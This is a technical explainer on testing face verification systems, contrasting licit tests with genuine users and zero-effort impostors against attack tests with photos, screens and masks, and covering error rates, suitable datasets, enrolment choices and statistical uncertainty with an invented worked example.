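# Licit and attack scenarios in face recognition testing: measuring accuracy and vulnerability to spoofing separately

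## Face verification and the two test scenarios

Face verification automatically checks whether a captured face matches the identity that the person at the camera claims. People use it to unlock phones, log in to computers and pass through airport gates. It can fail in two ways. The system may mistake one person for another because it rates their faces as similar, or it may accept an imitation, such as a photo of the account holder held up to the camera.

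Testers measure these two weaknesses separately, on the same enrolled people. In the licit scenario, people show their own faces, and some claim an identity that isn't theirs. The attack scenario uses only imitations of the enrolled people. A system can do well in the first scenario and poorly in the second. Mohammadi, Bhattacharjee and Marcel (2017), in *Deeply Vulnerable*, tested three neural networks that had each reached about 99% accuracy on a well-known collection of face photos, and found that they usually accepted more than 90% of the attacks.

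### From face to decision

Before a face verification system can check a person's identity, the person must enrol by providing one or more images. The system turns these into a reference, a compact numerical description that it stores under the person's identity (older papers call it a template or a model). Later, someone claims that identity, for example by typing a name or presenting a card. The camera takes a new sample, the probe, and the system converts it into the same kind of numerical description. The system then compares the probe with the reference and computes a score, which is higher the more alike the two are. If the score reaches a threshold that the operator has set in advance, the system accepts the claim; otherwise it rejects it. *Biometrics systems under spoofing attack* (Hadid, Evans and colleagues, 2015) describes the same process for biometric systems in general, including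 fingerprint and voice.

The study by Mohammadi and colleagues shows what the numbers look like in practice. Software first located the eyes, then rotated and scaled the picture until the line between them lay level and had a set length. A neural network, trained beforehand on a large collection of faces, turned the picture into a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers for the network called VGG-Face and of 128 for FaceNet. For a probe vector A and a reference vector B the score was their cosine similarity:

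score = (A · B) / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

The similarity equals 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and decreases as the angle between them grows. If a person had enrolled with several images, the VGG-Face system averaged the similarity over all of them.

Two pictures of one person never give identical vectors, because light, expression and camera angle change. The scores for genuine comparisons therefore vary. Scores for comparisons between different people fall in a lower range, and the two ranges usually overlap a little. A threshold inside the overlap accepts some impostors and rejects some rightful users. Raising it keeps out more of both, and lowering it does the reverse.

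No step in this chain checks whether the image came from a living face. An attack detector does this, but it is a separate component, and many of the systems researchers have tested do not have one.

### Three kinds of input

Chingovska, Anjos and Marcel (2014), in *Biometrics Evaluation under Spoofing Attacks*, sort presentations to the camera into three classes. A genuine user claims their own identity and shows their own face. A zero-effort impostor claims somebody else's identity but shows their own unaltered face, as when someone picks up a colleague's phone and looks at it. The third class is the presentation attack. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), the international standard for testing defences against such attacks, defines one as any presentation at the capture device made with the aim of interfering with the system's operation.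 The relevant aim here is to be accepted as a target person. The attacker's instrument may be a printed photo, a screen or a mask. The standard groups instruments made in the same way into a species, so silicone masks of twenty different people, all made by one method, are one species.

The system should accept genuine users and reject both zero-effort impostors and attacks. It doesn't need to tell an impostor from an attack, so its task is still a yes-or-no decision, as Chingovska and colleagues point out. The traditional test contains only genuine users and zero-effort impostors, so it can't measure vulnerability to attacks, however much data it includes. A zero-effort impostor's score depends on how much two people's faces happen to resemble each other. An attack deliberately copies the target's face, and its score depends on how much of that face the paper, screen or silicone preserves.

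The evidence suggests that making a system more accurate does not also make it more resistant to attacks. A system becomes accurate partly by discounting differences between pictures of the same person, and it may also discount the difference between a face and a photo of that face. Mohammadi and colleagues found that their networks tended to give genuine samples and attacks similar scores. They also cite TABULA RASA, a European research project on spoofing, in which the more accurate face recognition systems tended to be more vulnerable.

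Hadid and colleagues illustrate the gap with an artificial set of scores. At a threshold where the system rejects about 6% of genuine users, it accepts under 10% of zero-effort impostors but over 60% of attacks. Someone who saw only the first two figures would have no reason to suspect the third. Likewise, a system that rejected every photo and mask might still confuse two sisters, and an attack test would not reveal this.

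### The two scenarios

In the licit scenario, the positives are genuine comparisons, which the system should accept, and the negatives are zero-effort impostors. Anjos, Fierrez and colleagues (2012) call this the system's "normal operation mode" in *ICAO biometric databases of spoofing attacks*, a TABULA RASA project report. In the attack scenario, testers probe each person's reference only with presentation attacks that imitate that person, such as a photo of them.

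Three error rates come out of this. Write s for the score and τ for the threshold, and take a system that has no attack detector:

- FRR(τ), the false reject rate, is the share of genuine comparisons with s < τ.
- FAR(τ), the false accept rate, is the share of zero-effort impostors with s ≥ τ.
- IAPAR(τ), the impostor attack presentation accept rate, is the share of attacks of one species with s ≥ τ.

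The licit scenario yields FAR and FRR, and the attack scenario yields IAPAR. These rates are comparable only if both scenarios use the same references and threshold τ. Any difference between IAPAR and FAR then comes from the probes, and Hadid and colleagues use that difference to assess the system's vulnerability.

Not all papers define the second scenario the same way. Chingovska and colleagues define the "spoof scenario" as genuine users against attacks. Hadid and colleagues reach the same definition by replacing the zero-effort impostors in the licit test with attacks. Under this definition, the scenario has two classes and its own FRR.

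Working documentation often defines the spoof scenario more narrowly, as attacks only. In *Part 1*, a set of instructions for reproducing the experiments of a thesis on face anti-spoofing, the licit list matches every real sample with every person's model, while the spoof list matches each attack sample only with the model of the person it imitates. Idiap's *Presentation Attacks* documents a finger-vein dataset, but its vulnerability tests follow the same design, copying the recognition tests and replacing all the probes with attacks. Each reference is therefore compared with fewer probes than in the recognition tests, because an attack is valid only against the identity it imitates. *Real Masks and Spoof Faces* (2021), a study of recognition when people wear face masks, also compares its attacks with the imitated person's reference as a separate batch, alongside the genuine and zero-effort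 scores.

The two usages give the same numbers if the tester takes the genuine scores for the narrower list from the licit part. The attack list alone contains no genuine comparisons, so it cannot be used to calculate an FRR. It also cannot be used to set a threshold. Every probe on the list should be rejected, so errors on it are minimised by a threshold high enough to reject everyone, including the genuine user. The threshold has to come from other scores, normally the licit ones.

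The broader definition has its own risk, because it lets researchers compute a separate threshold for each scenario. Some early studies did this and reported two FRRs for one system. Chingovska and colleagues object that a system in use has a single threshold, and the objection seems decisive.

### Scenario and protocol

A scenario defines which classes of comparison a test contains. Its protocol specifies exactly who is enrolled, from which samples, and which probe is compared with which reference. Two laboratories can both run the licit scenario on the same system and get different error rates because their protocols differ.

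Anjos and colleagues divide the 50 people in TABULA RASA's two-dimensional face database into 15 for training, 15 for setting the threshold and 20 for the final test, with nobody in more than one group. Each person also recorded two enrolment videos. The training group's enrolment videos are used to build a general model of faces, which the project's own recognition system needs before it can enrol anyone. The other two groups' enrolment videos supply the references. The test group has 80 further videos of real access attempts and 400 of attacks. A tester who enrolled people from one video instead of two, or left out the attacks in poor light, would be using a new protocol but still running the same two scenarios.

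The "attack protocols" in Idiap's *The Replay Database*, the documentation of a public collection of face attacks, can be confused with the attack scenario. They are six lists for testing attack detectors, sorted by what the attacker showed the camera (a print, a phone, a tablet, any photo, any video, or everything together). A detector only labels each sample as an attack or not, without comparing it with a reference. An error rate from such a list is therefore not an IAPAR, and it doesn't show how many of the missed attacks the verification system would have accepted as the target.

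### How the split arose

One group of researchers built systems to separate genuine users from zero-effort impostors, while another built detectors to separate real faces from attacks. Each group evaluated its own systems as an ordinary two-class problem, and Chingovska and colleagues complained in 2014 that the relation between the two problems had been mostly disregarded. The two fit together badly because a zero-effort impostor is a negative for a recognition system but a positive for a detector, which is shown a live face in the ordinary way.

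Much of the pressure to join them came from demonstrations on real products. Chingovska (2015), in *Trustworthy Biometric Verification under Spoofing Attacks*, traces these demonstrations back to 2002, when Matsumoto and colleagues deceived several commercial fingerprint readers with artificial fingers. Hadid and colleagues recount that, at the Black Hat security conference in 2009, researchers from Hanoi used photographs to get past the face log-in on laptops from three manufacturers. The TABULA RASA project began in 2010. By February 2012 it had produced separate protocols for "licit biometric transactions" and for spoofing attacks, covering face, iris and fingerprint. The 2014 paper then stated the two scenarios in general form.

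Authors had meanwhile used inconsistent names for the errors. The worst case is FAR, which in the report by Anjos and colleagues means accepted zero-effort impostors in the licit protocol and, one page later, accepted attacks in the spoofing protocol. SFAR usually stands for "spoof false acceptance rate", but Chingovska, who collected the competing names, also found it used for a "system false acceptance rate" that counts impostors and attacks together. A reader comparing error rates from older papers first has to check which inputs each denominator includes.

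| Current name | Meaning | Older or alternative names |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Stored representation of an enrolled person | Template, model |
| Presentation attack | Imitation or disguise shown to the camera | Spoofing attack |
| Attack scenario | References probed with attacks | Spoof scenario |
| FRR | Genuine users rejected | False negative rate; often FNMR |
| FAR | Zero-effort impostors accepted | False positive rate; often FMR |
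| IAPAR | Attacks of one species accepted by the whole system | SFAR, IAPMR, attack success rate; sometimes FAR |
| APCER | Attacks that the detector classes as bona fide | False living rate, false spoof acceptance rate; sometimes FAR |
| BPCER | Bona fide presentations that the detector classes as attacks | False fake rate, false alarm rate; sometimes FRR |

"Bona fide", in the last two rows, means a presentation made in the way the system's operator intends. FMR and FNMR, the false match and false non-match rates, measure errors at the comparison step alone. FAR and FRR measure errors over whole transactions, including repeated attempts and failures to capture a usable image. A fixed collection of recordings has no repeated attempts or failed captures, so Chingovska and colleagues treat FMR and FNMR as equivalent to FAR and FRR there. The two pairs are no longer equivalent once a detector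 can reject a user regardless of the comparison score.

The terminology is still not fully consistent. Marcel (2025), in the lecture slides *Face Presentation Attack Detection*, still lists IAPAR, IAPMR and SFAR as three names for one rate. The 2023 standard added RIAPAR, the sum of IAPAR and FRR at the same threshold. Its entry for RIAPAR mistakenly expands IAPAR as an "identification rate", though its entry for IAPAR correctly uses "accept rate".

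### Outside both scenarios

Both scenarios concern verification, where the system compares a probe with the one identity claimed. Identification, the search for a face among many references, needs other measures, which ISO/IEC defines separately. All the attacks are impersonations. Chingovska notes that a person who wants to avoid recognition needs no particular target; a scarf or a generic mask may be enough. For such a person a rejection can count as success, so IAPAR is the wrong measure.

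The last limit concerns where the attack takes place. *Introduction to Presentation Attack Detection in Face Biometrics and Recent Advances* (2021) separates presentation attacks, which target the sensor, from indirect attacks on points further inside the system. A video injected into the data stream behind the camera is an indirect attack, and ISO/IEC excludes all such attacks from the standard's scope. The two kinds also need different defences. Hadid and colleagues observe that encryption can protect the connection between camera and software but does nothing against a photo held in front of the lens.

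## Choosing the data and enrolling the identities

To run both scenarios, a tester needs three kinds of recording of every person in the test: enrolment samples, genuine samples from a later occasion, and attack samples that imitate that person. Chingovska and colleagues write the three together as a tuple. In slightly simplified notation, a dataset of N identities is

D = {(eᵢ, rᵢ, aᵢ) : i = 1, …, N}

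where e stands for enrolment, r for real access and a for attack. Let f be the function that turns samples into a reference, so that Mᵢ = f(eᵢ), and let g be the function that compares a probe with a reference. The scores are then

- g(rᵢ, Mᵢ) for genuine comparisons,
- g(rᵢ, Mⱼ), with i ≠ j, for zero-effort impostors,
- g(aᵢ, Mᵢ) for attacks.

Genuine, zero-effort impostor and spoofing attack comparisons all use a reference, so a dataset without enrolment samples yields no scores. A dataset doesn't need separate recordings of impostors, because the tester can create zero-effort impostor comparisons by comparing one person's genuine sample with another person's reference.

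### Which datasets qualify

Many collections of face attacks lack separate enrolment data because their makers designed them for attack detectors, which need no references. Chingovska reviewed the public collections in 2015 and found three without such data: NUAA (15 people), CASIA-FASD (50) and MSU-MFSD (35).

Setting aside some of the live samples for enrolment works poorly in both CASIA-FASD and NUAA. CASIA-FASD has 150 live videos, three per person, from three cameras of different quality. Enrolling from one video leaves two genuine probes per person, and a rejection may then reflect the change of camera more than any difficulty with the face. NUAA has 5,105 live images, an average of 340 per person, from only three sessions. A random split would put nearly identical images in both the enrolment and probe sets, making the FRR look far too low. Splitting by session would help, but each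 laboratory would still be inventing its own protocol, so nobody could compare the results.

Chingovska and colleagues therefore used Replay-Attack, the Idiap collection of photo and video attacks on 50 people. It reserves two live videos per person, from a separate session, for enrolment. 3DMAD, a collection of mask attacks on 17 people, also meets the requirement because testers can enrol people from its first session and take genuine probes from its second. According to *Deep Learning Models for Robust Facial Liveness Detection* (2025), each person recorded five live videos in each of these sessions, which were about two weeks apart, and a single operator performed the mask attacks in a third session.

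SOTERIA follows the same plan on a larger scale. Ramoly, Komaty and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel and Responsible Dataset for Face Presentation Attack Detection*, recorded 70 volunteers with five smartphones in two sessions, generally about three weeks apart. They used recordings from the first session for enrollment and recordings from the second as probes. They made more than 24,000 attacks from the volunteers' own live recordings, so every person has all three parts of the tuple.

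Newer datasets are not necessarily better in this respect. Manasa, Patwardhan and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks*, filmed 100 people over three sessions and collected 51,218 attack images using 28 nylon masks. However, they bought the masks online, printed with other people's faces. The dataset therefore has no attacks on the 100 volunteers and no live samples of the 28 identities on the masks. A tester could run a licit scenario on the volunteers, using one session for enrolment, but could not run an attack scenario on anybody. Manasa and colleagues report only detector errors, for which the data are sufficient.

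A dataset can also appear to have all three parts when one of them is unsuitable. In *Ghost Attack*, Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026) tested an optical projection attack on 100 identities from an older photo collection. Their genuine samples are the stored photos, shown on a laptop and photographed again. Each genuine comparison thus matches a picture with a copy of itself, with no change of expression, pose or age, so the FRR is bound to look good. The impostor scores come from three other collections, with different people and cameras. Fitzsimmons and Czajka argue, partly from the high match rates, that living subjects would not have changed their conclusions. This argument gives little support to the licit half, because a picture would be expected to match its own copy well. The attack half is better supported, although its acceptance rates depend on a threshold derived from the borrowed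 impostor scores.

Ibsen, Ide and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems*, used 100 T-shirts printed with faces, from a collection that researchers have been able to request since 2023. The faces are computer-generated (da/sec, *T-shirt Face Presentation Attack (TFPA) database*, 2023) and belong to no real person, so no genuine samples of them can exist. The collection also includes 19 live people, but theirs are not the faces on the shirts.

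| Dataset | Enrolment samples | Genuine samples of the attacked people | Scenarios it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| NUAA, CASIA-FASD, MSU-MFSD | None set apart | Yes | Neither, without an improvised split |
| Replay-Attack | Separate session | Yes | Both |
| 3DMAD | First session | Second session | Both |
| SOTERIA | First session | Second session | Both |
| T-shirt database | Only the printed image | Impossible | Attack only |
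| Nylon masks | None of the attacked people | None | Licit only, on other people |
| Ghost Attack data | Stored photo | The same photo, re-photographed | Attack; licit result flattered |

### How enrolment choices bias the results

Chingovska and colleagues recommend dividing a dataset into training, development and test sets, preferably with no person in more than one. A network that has trained on the test people has already learned to tell them apart, which lowers both FAR and FRR. Choosing the threshold using the test people's scores has a similar effect, because the threshold then fits chance variation in those scores. This also shifts IAPAR up or down.

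Even when the tester trains nothing, the test data may include people whose pictures were used to train the recognition network. Ramoly and colleagues point out that CelebA-Spoof, one of the largest attack collections, took its live pictures from the web. Developers who trained a recognition network on web photos may have used pictures of the same people. Recruiting volunteers makes this overlap unlikely and also avoids a legal problem, since Ramoly and colleagues consider collections gathered from the web without consent incompatible with most data protection laws.

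The number of people matters more than the number of images. *Decoupled Representation Learning for Face Presentation Attack Detection under Smart Glass Capture* (2026) introduces a dataset with 72,000 attack images, but they all show the same four silicone masks on 15 wearers. An attack scenario built from these images would have at most four targets, and if one mask were a poor likeness, a quarter of the attacks would fail together.

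Several good enrolment samples usually make a reference more representative of the person, so genuine scores rise and the FRR falls. The same reference is likely to match a good imitation better as well. With poor enrolment, the system rejects more genuine users, and it may also reject more attacks because nothing matches a blurred reference well, so a low IAPAR from such a test is not evidence that the system resists attacks. If quality checks at enrolment are strict, people whose faces the camera captures badly may fail to enrol, and they are then left out of every later error rate. ISO/IEC requires a report on tests of the enrolment process to describe any special quality thresholds and the number and length of the presentations. A tester preparing the two scenarios would do well to record the same details, along with the number of people who failed to enrol.

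The time between enrolment and probing mainly affects the genuine scores. If both take place in one session, the person has the same haircut, looks equally tired and is often in the same light, so the FRR is lower than it would be in use. A shared session raises the scores of zero-effort impostors much less, because the faces still differ.

The right choice of camera depends on the application. A phone enrols and verifies its owner with the same camera, while an airport gate may compare a live face with a passport photo taken years earlier on other equipment. A test should copy the arrangement it is meant to assess. Genuine probes and attacks should be captured with the same camera in similar conditions, even if enrolment used a different camera. Otherwise the gap between their scores combines the effect of the imitation with the effect of the camera. 3DMAD uses the same camera throughout,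 but all its attacks and none of its live samples come from the third session, so differences between sessions could also affect the gap.

With several enrolment samples, the tester can build one combined reference or keep several. Instead of averaging the scores, as Mohammadi and colleagues did with VGG-Face, a system can take the best match. For a person i with k references, the score of a probe x is then

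s = max{g(x, Mᵢ₁), …, g(x, Mᵢₖ)}

Adding a reference can never lower the best-match score. At a fixed threshold, the FRR can therefore only fall or stay the same, while FAR and IAPAR can only rise or stay the same. It is also important to know where an attack came from, because if the attacker has copied one of the k enrolment pictures, the best-match rule uses the score for that picture alone, whereas averaging dilutes it with the scores for the others.

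### The people in an attack test

A live licit test needs people who show their own faces and staff who run the equipment. An attack test has more parts to fill, and ISO/IEC requires the report to define four of them:

- The test subject makes ordinary bona fide presentations and, in some tests, deliberately irregular ones, such as an extreme facial expression.
- The presenter wears the instrument or holds it up to the camera.
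- The source is the person whose face the instrument copies.
- The creator designs and makes the instrument species. This may be a person or an automated process.

The report must also give the number of people in each role, their experience with attacks and any case of one person filling several roles, because the same species can perform differently depending on who presents it. The creator of an instrument often knows best how to present it, and an experienced presenter may succeed where a beginner fails. Sometimes the presenter hardly matters. According to the standard, if an assistant merely holds up a mask, a machine could do it instead and the test would be just as meaningful.

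According to the standard, some tests require the source to be enrolled. The attack scenario is one of them, since the system cannot accept anyone as the source without the source's reference. In a test of a detector alone, the sources can be people who are not enrolled, like those pictured on the 28 nylon masks.

In a full-system test of impersonation, by contrast, presenters may not carry out presentations in which they are enrolled as a bona fide reference, because the system might compare the presenter's own features beneath the instrument. A mask with openings leaves the eyes and perhaps the mouth visible. The risk is greater with the T-shirts. When the wearer stood normally, all three of the face detectors that Ibsen and colleagues tried found both the wearer's real face and the printed one in every recording. If the system then matched the real face with the wearer's own reference,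 the tester would record a successful attack when the system had simply recognised the wearer.

In verification this can happen only if the claimed identity is the presenter's own. When someone wearing a mask of a colleague claims the colleague's identity, the presenter's own enrolment shouldn't affect the score, unless the system adjusts its scores by comparing the probe with other enrolled people. The rule can therefore be read narrowly. Recruiting presenters who are not enrolled at all is still safer, because it avoids any dispute about how to read the rule and guards against errors in the list of claims. The same person can be the source for one attack and the presenter of another, but under the standard they should never be both in the same presentation.

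Having more than one person present each attack instrument helps a tester check whether success depended on the presenter. Ibsen and colleagues' data allow this check because at least two people wore each T-shirt. In 3DMAD, one operator presented every mask, so a tester can't separate the operator's influence from that of the masks.

Presenters who want to avoid recognition must be enrolled, because the test measures whether the system still recognises them.

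### Which picture the attack copies

Every impersonation starts from an image of the target, and the enrolment image is the easiest for a tester to use. Using it simulates an attacker who has the reference itself. Ibsen and colleagues give the example of someone holding the identity document whose photo the system uses for comparison. ISO/IEC also mentions attackers who reconstruct a face from a stored template.

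Making the attack instrument from the enrolment image is fair if an attacker could realistically have that image, but otherwise it makes the attack too easy. The instrument has the same expression, pose and hairstyle as the reference, and it may well score higher than the real person does a year later. The IAPAR of about 99% that Ibsen and colleagues cite for T-shirts applies when the attacker has the reference image, so an operator can't infer much from it about an attacker who has only a holiday photo.

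If the source is a different picture, its quality still matters. ISO/IEC distinguishes cooperative from non-cooperative acquisition and expects cooperative sources to give better copies in some cases, which can affect both detection and matching. Chingovska's examples are a mugshot that the user posed for and a picture taken from a distance or downloaded from the internet. An attacker usually has to use whatever pictures are available, whereas volunteers tend to supply good ones. The 3DMAD masks were made from frontal and profile photos of each person, and the SOTERIA attacks from videos that people recorded of themselves with a dedicated application. Results on these datasets therefore apply to an attacker who has fairly good source material.

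Ramoly and colleagues varied the attacker's effort in their phone replays. For one group they copied only the best live recording of each person, and for the other they copied every live recording once. The second group must therefore include copies from both the enrolment and probe sessions. Anyone reusing the data should sort these attacks by source session, to avoid averaging attackers who had the enrolment recording with those who did not.

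When an attack copies a genuine probe, the tester can score both against the same reference, and the difference is how much the paper, screen or mask lowered the score. This is a good way to study the attack instrument, though few real attackers would have that particular recording. ISO/IEC requires the report to describe how testers sourced the faces, and a reader should check this description before comparing two IAPARs.

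### Attacks at enrolment

Both scenarios assume that each reference shows the live face of the right person. ISO/IEC treats attacks on enrolment as a separate kind of evaluation with its own reporting rules. The standard's examples include enrolling another person's features, synthetic features that belong to nobody, and "universal" features common to many people. It uses the term "lamb artefacts" for artefacts used at enrolment to make later impersonation succeed more often.

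An operator often supervises enrolment and may notice a mask. Quality checks can be stricter than in later use, and the person may have to present their face several times. A test of enrolment attacks has to reproduce these safeguards, and its report has to state how much the operator could see. The test mainly checks whether a false reference gets into the system.

References enrolled with a spoof would make the error rates meaningless in either the licit or the attack scenario. Suppose somebody enrols under Anna's name while wearing a mask of Ben. Ben's live face may then match Anna's reference, and the licit test would count a false accept even though the comparison had worked correctly. The system would probably reject Anna, and the test would count a false reject too. Testers therefore supervise enrolment, confirm each person's identity and inspect the images. With a recorded dataset,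 they can at least check that the enrolment files are labelled correctly.

### The set-up of an invented example

The following test is invented, and later sections reuse its numbers. A laboratory enrols 40 test identities, each with one reference from a supervised session. Three weeks later, each person returns and provides 4 genuine probes on the same camera. The laboratory also takes a separate, cooperative photo and video of each person and uses them to make two instrument species: printed photos and videos shown on a screen. Presenters who are not enrolled show each species 5 times per identity. A different group of people serves as the development set.

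| Invented test | Per identity | For all 40 identities |
|---|---|---|
| References | 1 | 40 |
| Genuine probes | 4 | 160 |
| Printed-photo attacks | 5 | 200 |
| Screen attacks | 5 | 200 |

The 400 attacks use only 40 faces, and the five presentations of one print are far from independent. Certification schemes set their own minimum numbers of people. The invented data set is small enough that a single enrolment mistake would noticeably change the results. If the laboratory stored a stranger's picture under one person's name and that person's reference under an unused name, the system would probably reject all 4 of the person's genuine probes, raising the FRR by 2.5 percentage points. It would probably also reject the 5 printed-photo attacks on that person, and if those attacks would otherwise have succeeded, the IAPAR for prints would fall by 2.5 points.

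## Running the licit scenario

The laboratory in the invented example has 40 references and 160 genuine probes. It now compares every probe with every reference, a procedure known as full cross-comparison. Each probe produces one genuine score, against the person's own reference, and 39 zero-effort impostor scores, against everyone else's. As Chingovska and colleagues point out, N people with M probes each give N × (N − 1) × M impostor comparisons. For the invented test:

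- genuine comparisons: 40 × 4 = 160
- impostor comparisons: 40 × 39 × 4 = 6,240

Under *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), the test rules of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that certifies log-in and identity-checking products, only the genuine attempts take place in front of the camera. Software makes the impostor comparisons later from the stored samples. Before making these comparisons, the laboratory must check the software by rerunning the stored genuine attempts offline and confirming that every decision is the same as it was live. The laboratory must also keep every sample, whether or not it matched. Some products save a sample only after a successful match, so a test that relied on their records would miss many false rejections.

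The laboratory fixed its threshold beforehand on the development set. At that threshold the invented results are:

| Invented test, licit scenario | Comparisons | Errors | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 160 | 3 rejected | FRR 1.9% |
| Zero-effort impostor | 6,240 | 6 accepted | FAR 0.096% |

With only 6 false accepts, one labelling error could more than double the count. If a volunteer had enrolled twice under different names, 8 of the "impostor" comparisons would be between images of the same person, and the count could rise to 14. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026), a study of how overlap between training and test data inflates accuracy, removes such duplicates from the test set for this reason. A tester should look at the images behind the highest impostor scores before reporting a FAR.

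### Comparisons and transactions

The two rates in this invented example are, strictly, a false match rate (FMR) and a false non-match rate (FNMR). They equal the false acceptance rate (FAR) and false rejection rate (FRR) only because every transaction was a single attempt and the camera always captured a usable image. The rates can differ in real products, where a phone may take several pictures before accepting or rejecting the user, or prompt the user to move out of the dark and try again.

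If a transaction is one attempt, and a share FTA of attempts fails to produce a usable image (a failure to acquire), then

FRR = FTA + (1 − FTA) × FNMR

FAR = (1 − FTA) × FMR

Suppose the camera in the invented test had failed to capture an image on 4 of the 160 attempts, and the system had rejected 3 of the remaining 156. The FNMR would still be 1.9%, but genuine users would have been turned away on 7 of the 160 attempts, an FRR of 4.4%. The FIDO Alliance counts a genuine transaction as a false reject if all its attempts end in capture failures. It leaves these failures out of the FAR, which is calculated from stored samples and therefore covers only successful captures.

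Extra attempts help rightful users and impostors alike. If a system allows k attempts and accepts after any match, and if errors on successive attempts are independent,

FAR = 1 − (1 − FMR)ᵏ

FRR = FNMRᵏ

With three attempts, the invented rates would become a FAR of 0.29% and an FRR of about 7 in a million. That FRR is not believable, because someone whom the system rejects for wearing new glasses is still wearing them on the next attempt. A stranger who doesn't resemble the owner also gains little from trying again, so the FAR probably rises by less than the formula implies. A tester should therefore run and record whole transactions instead of calculating their error rates from single comparisons. A device may also allow more than one transaction. FIDO Alliance gives the example of a device that allows five before it falls back on a PIN or another method, which gives whoever finds the phone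 five chances.

The FIDO Alliance declares a failure to enrol after three unsuccessful enrolment transactions and has the laboratory recruit a replacement. This maintains the number of participants, but the FRR then excludes the people who could not enrol. If the hypothetical laboratory had needed 42 volunteers to obtain 40 references, nearly 5% of the volunteers would have been unable to use the system.

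### How much the error counts can support

Another 40 people would have produced different counts. Two rules of thumb indicate how different, and both assume independent comparisons.

The rule of 3 applies when a test finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of N comparisons without an error is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/N, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. For 80% confidence, which the FIDO Alliance uses, the limit is 1.61/N. If a test has no errors in 300 comparisons, the true rate could therefore still be up to 1%, at 95% confidence.

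The rule of 30 applies to tests that find errors. With at least 30 errors, a tester can be 90% confident that the true rate lies within 30% of the measured one. The relative standard error of a count of k rare events is about 1/√k, and 90% of a normal distribution lies within 1.645 standard errors of its mean, so the margin for 30 errors is 1.645/√30, or about 30%. The invented test has 6 false accepts and 3 false rejects. At the same rates, the laboratory would need 31,200 impostor comparisons and 1,600 genuine ones to expect 30 of each error.

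Greater precision requires many more comparisons. *On the Reliability of Biometric Datasets* (2025) gives the number needed to come within 10% of the true rate with 95% confidence as 370 divided by the error rate. At the invented rates, that is about 385,000 impostor comparisons and 20,000 genuine ones.

A small test also can't measure very low FARs above zero. In *Regional Complementarity and Learned Weighting for Occluded Face Verification* (2026), a study of partly covered faces, the smallest possible FAR above zero on masked faces was 1 in 376, or 0.27%. The paper also reports a result for a FAR of at most 0.1%, but correctly warns that this means only that the test accepted no impostors, not that the rate in the wider population is below 0.1%. By the rule of 3, no errors in 376 comparisons would put the upper limit on that population rate at 0.8%.

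### Forty people behind 6,240 comparisons

The 6,240 comparisons are far from independent. Forty people form only 780 pairs, and each pair accounts for 8 comparisons because each person's four probes are compared with the other person's reference. If two people look alike, several of their 8 comparisons are likely to produce false matches. Each person also belongs to 39 pairs, so one blurred reference that matches many faces can cause errors in many of those pairs.

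The effect on the uncertainty can be written down. Let V be the variance of the error rate from pair to pair, and C the covariance between two pairs that have a person in common. For G people,

Var(FAR) = 2 / (G(G − 1)) × [V + 2(G − 2)C]

With 40 people, the factor in front of C is 76, so a covariance of only V/76, far too small to notice in the data, doubles the variance of the FAR. As G grows, this variance approaches 4C/G, so it falls as the number of people rises, not the number of photos.

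In *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023) simulated two algorithms with the same true FAR of 10% and compared them on 50 people with 5 images each. Intervals that ignored the dependence were so narrow that a tester could have declared one algorithm better. Fogliato et al. recommend the Wilson interval, a standard interval for proportions that still works near zero, with its variance adjusted for dependence. Without the adjustment, the Wilson interval for the invented FAR runs from 0.044% to 0.21%. If the data were equivalent to only 780 independent comparisons, one per pair of people, it would run from 0.014% to 0.67%.

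*Contamination at the Operating Point* also counts pairs of people, and marks an FMR as under-resolved if the expected number of false matches at that rate is below ten. A well-known test set from the WebFace260M collection has 2,478 people, who form about 3.07 million pairs. These would yield 31 false matches at an FMR of 1 in 100,000 but only 3 at 1 in a million, so the lower rate is under-resolved, even though the set appears large enough to measure an FMR of 1 in 100 million. By the same standard, the invented test can't support any FMR below 1.3%. Its FAR of 0.096% is correct for the test itself but is a poor estimate of the system's true rate.

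Published figures need the same scrutiny. Chingovska and colleagues report a FAR of 0.00% and an FRR of 0.17% for one of the four systems they tested on Replay-Attack. The test group in that collection has 20 people and 80 genuine videos, so a single rejected video would make the FRR 1.25%. The 0.17% must therefore be calculated over a smaller unit, presumably individual frames, and neighbouring frames are almost identical. The FAR of 0.00% is based on 190 pairs of people, for which the rule of 3 gives an upper limit of 1.6%.

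A tester can estimate the uncertainty by resampling people, a form of bootstrapping. The tester draws 40 people at random from the 40, allowing repeats, recalculates the error rate from their comparisons, and repeats this at least a thousand times. The spread of the results indicates how much the rate depends on who took part. Suppose all 6 false accepts in the invented test involved the same person. About 36% of the draws would leave that person out and so contain no false accepts. If the 6 errors came from separate pairs, the results would vary much less, although the FAR in the table would be the same.

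The way the resampling is done affects the width of the interval. Fogliato and colleagues found that two methods common in face recognition gave FAR intervals that were too narrow, including one that draws people and keeps every comparison involving them. They also found that resampling in general works badly when errors are very rare; with no errors, every draw gives an error rate of zero. FIDO Alliance prescribes a version that draws people, then a fresh set of other people's references for each of them, then transactions. Because the references are drawn separately for each person, a reference that many strangers match is never left out for everyone at once, so the method probably understates the uncertainty when such references exist. FIDO Alliance's own simulation would not have revealed this, because it scattered the errors at random over 298,900 comparisons.

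The remedy is simpler for the FRR, since each genuine comparison involves one person. When a test finds no false rejects, the FIDO Alliance applies the rule of 3 to the number of people, not the number of transactions. Forty people with no false rejects would give a 95% upper limit of 7.5%, however many probes each person provided.

### Which impostors to compare

Full cross-comparison pairs people regardless of how alike they look, so a young man may be compared with an old woman or with his own brother. Most of these pairs are easy to tell apart, which lowers the FAR. Suppose that half of the 40 people in the invented test are women, and that all 6 false accepts occurred between people of the same sex. Only 3,040 of the 6,240 comparisons are same-sex, so the FAR among them is 0.20%, about twice the overall figure.

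In its report on demographic effects in face recognition, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2019) compared eight ways of pairing impostors, from no restriction to pairs with the same country, sex and age group. NIST cautions that even the closest pairs differ in ways it has no record of, such as height and hair colour. For a collection of 8.2 million police photos, NIST made impostor comparisons only between people of the same sex and race, with about 3 million for each of six groups. Comparing every photo with every other would have required more than 30 trillion comparisons.

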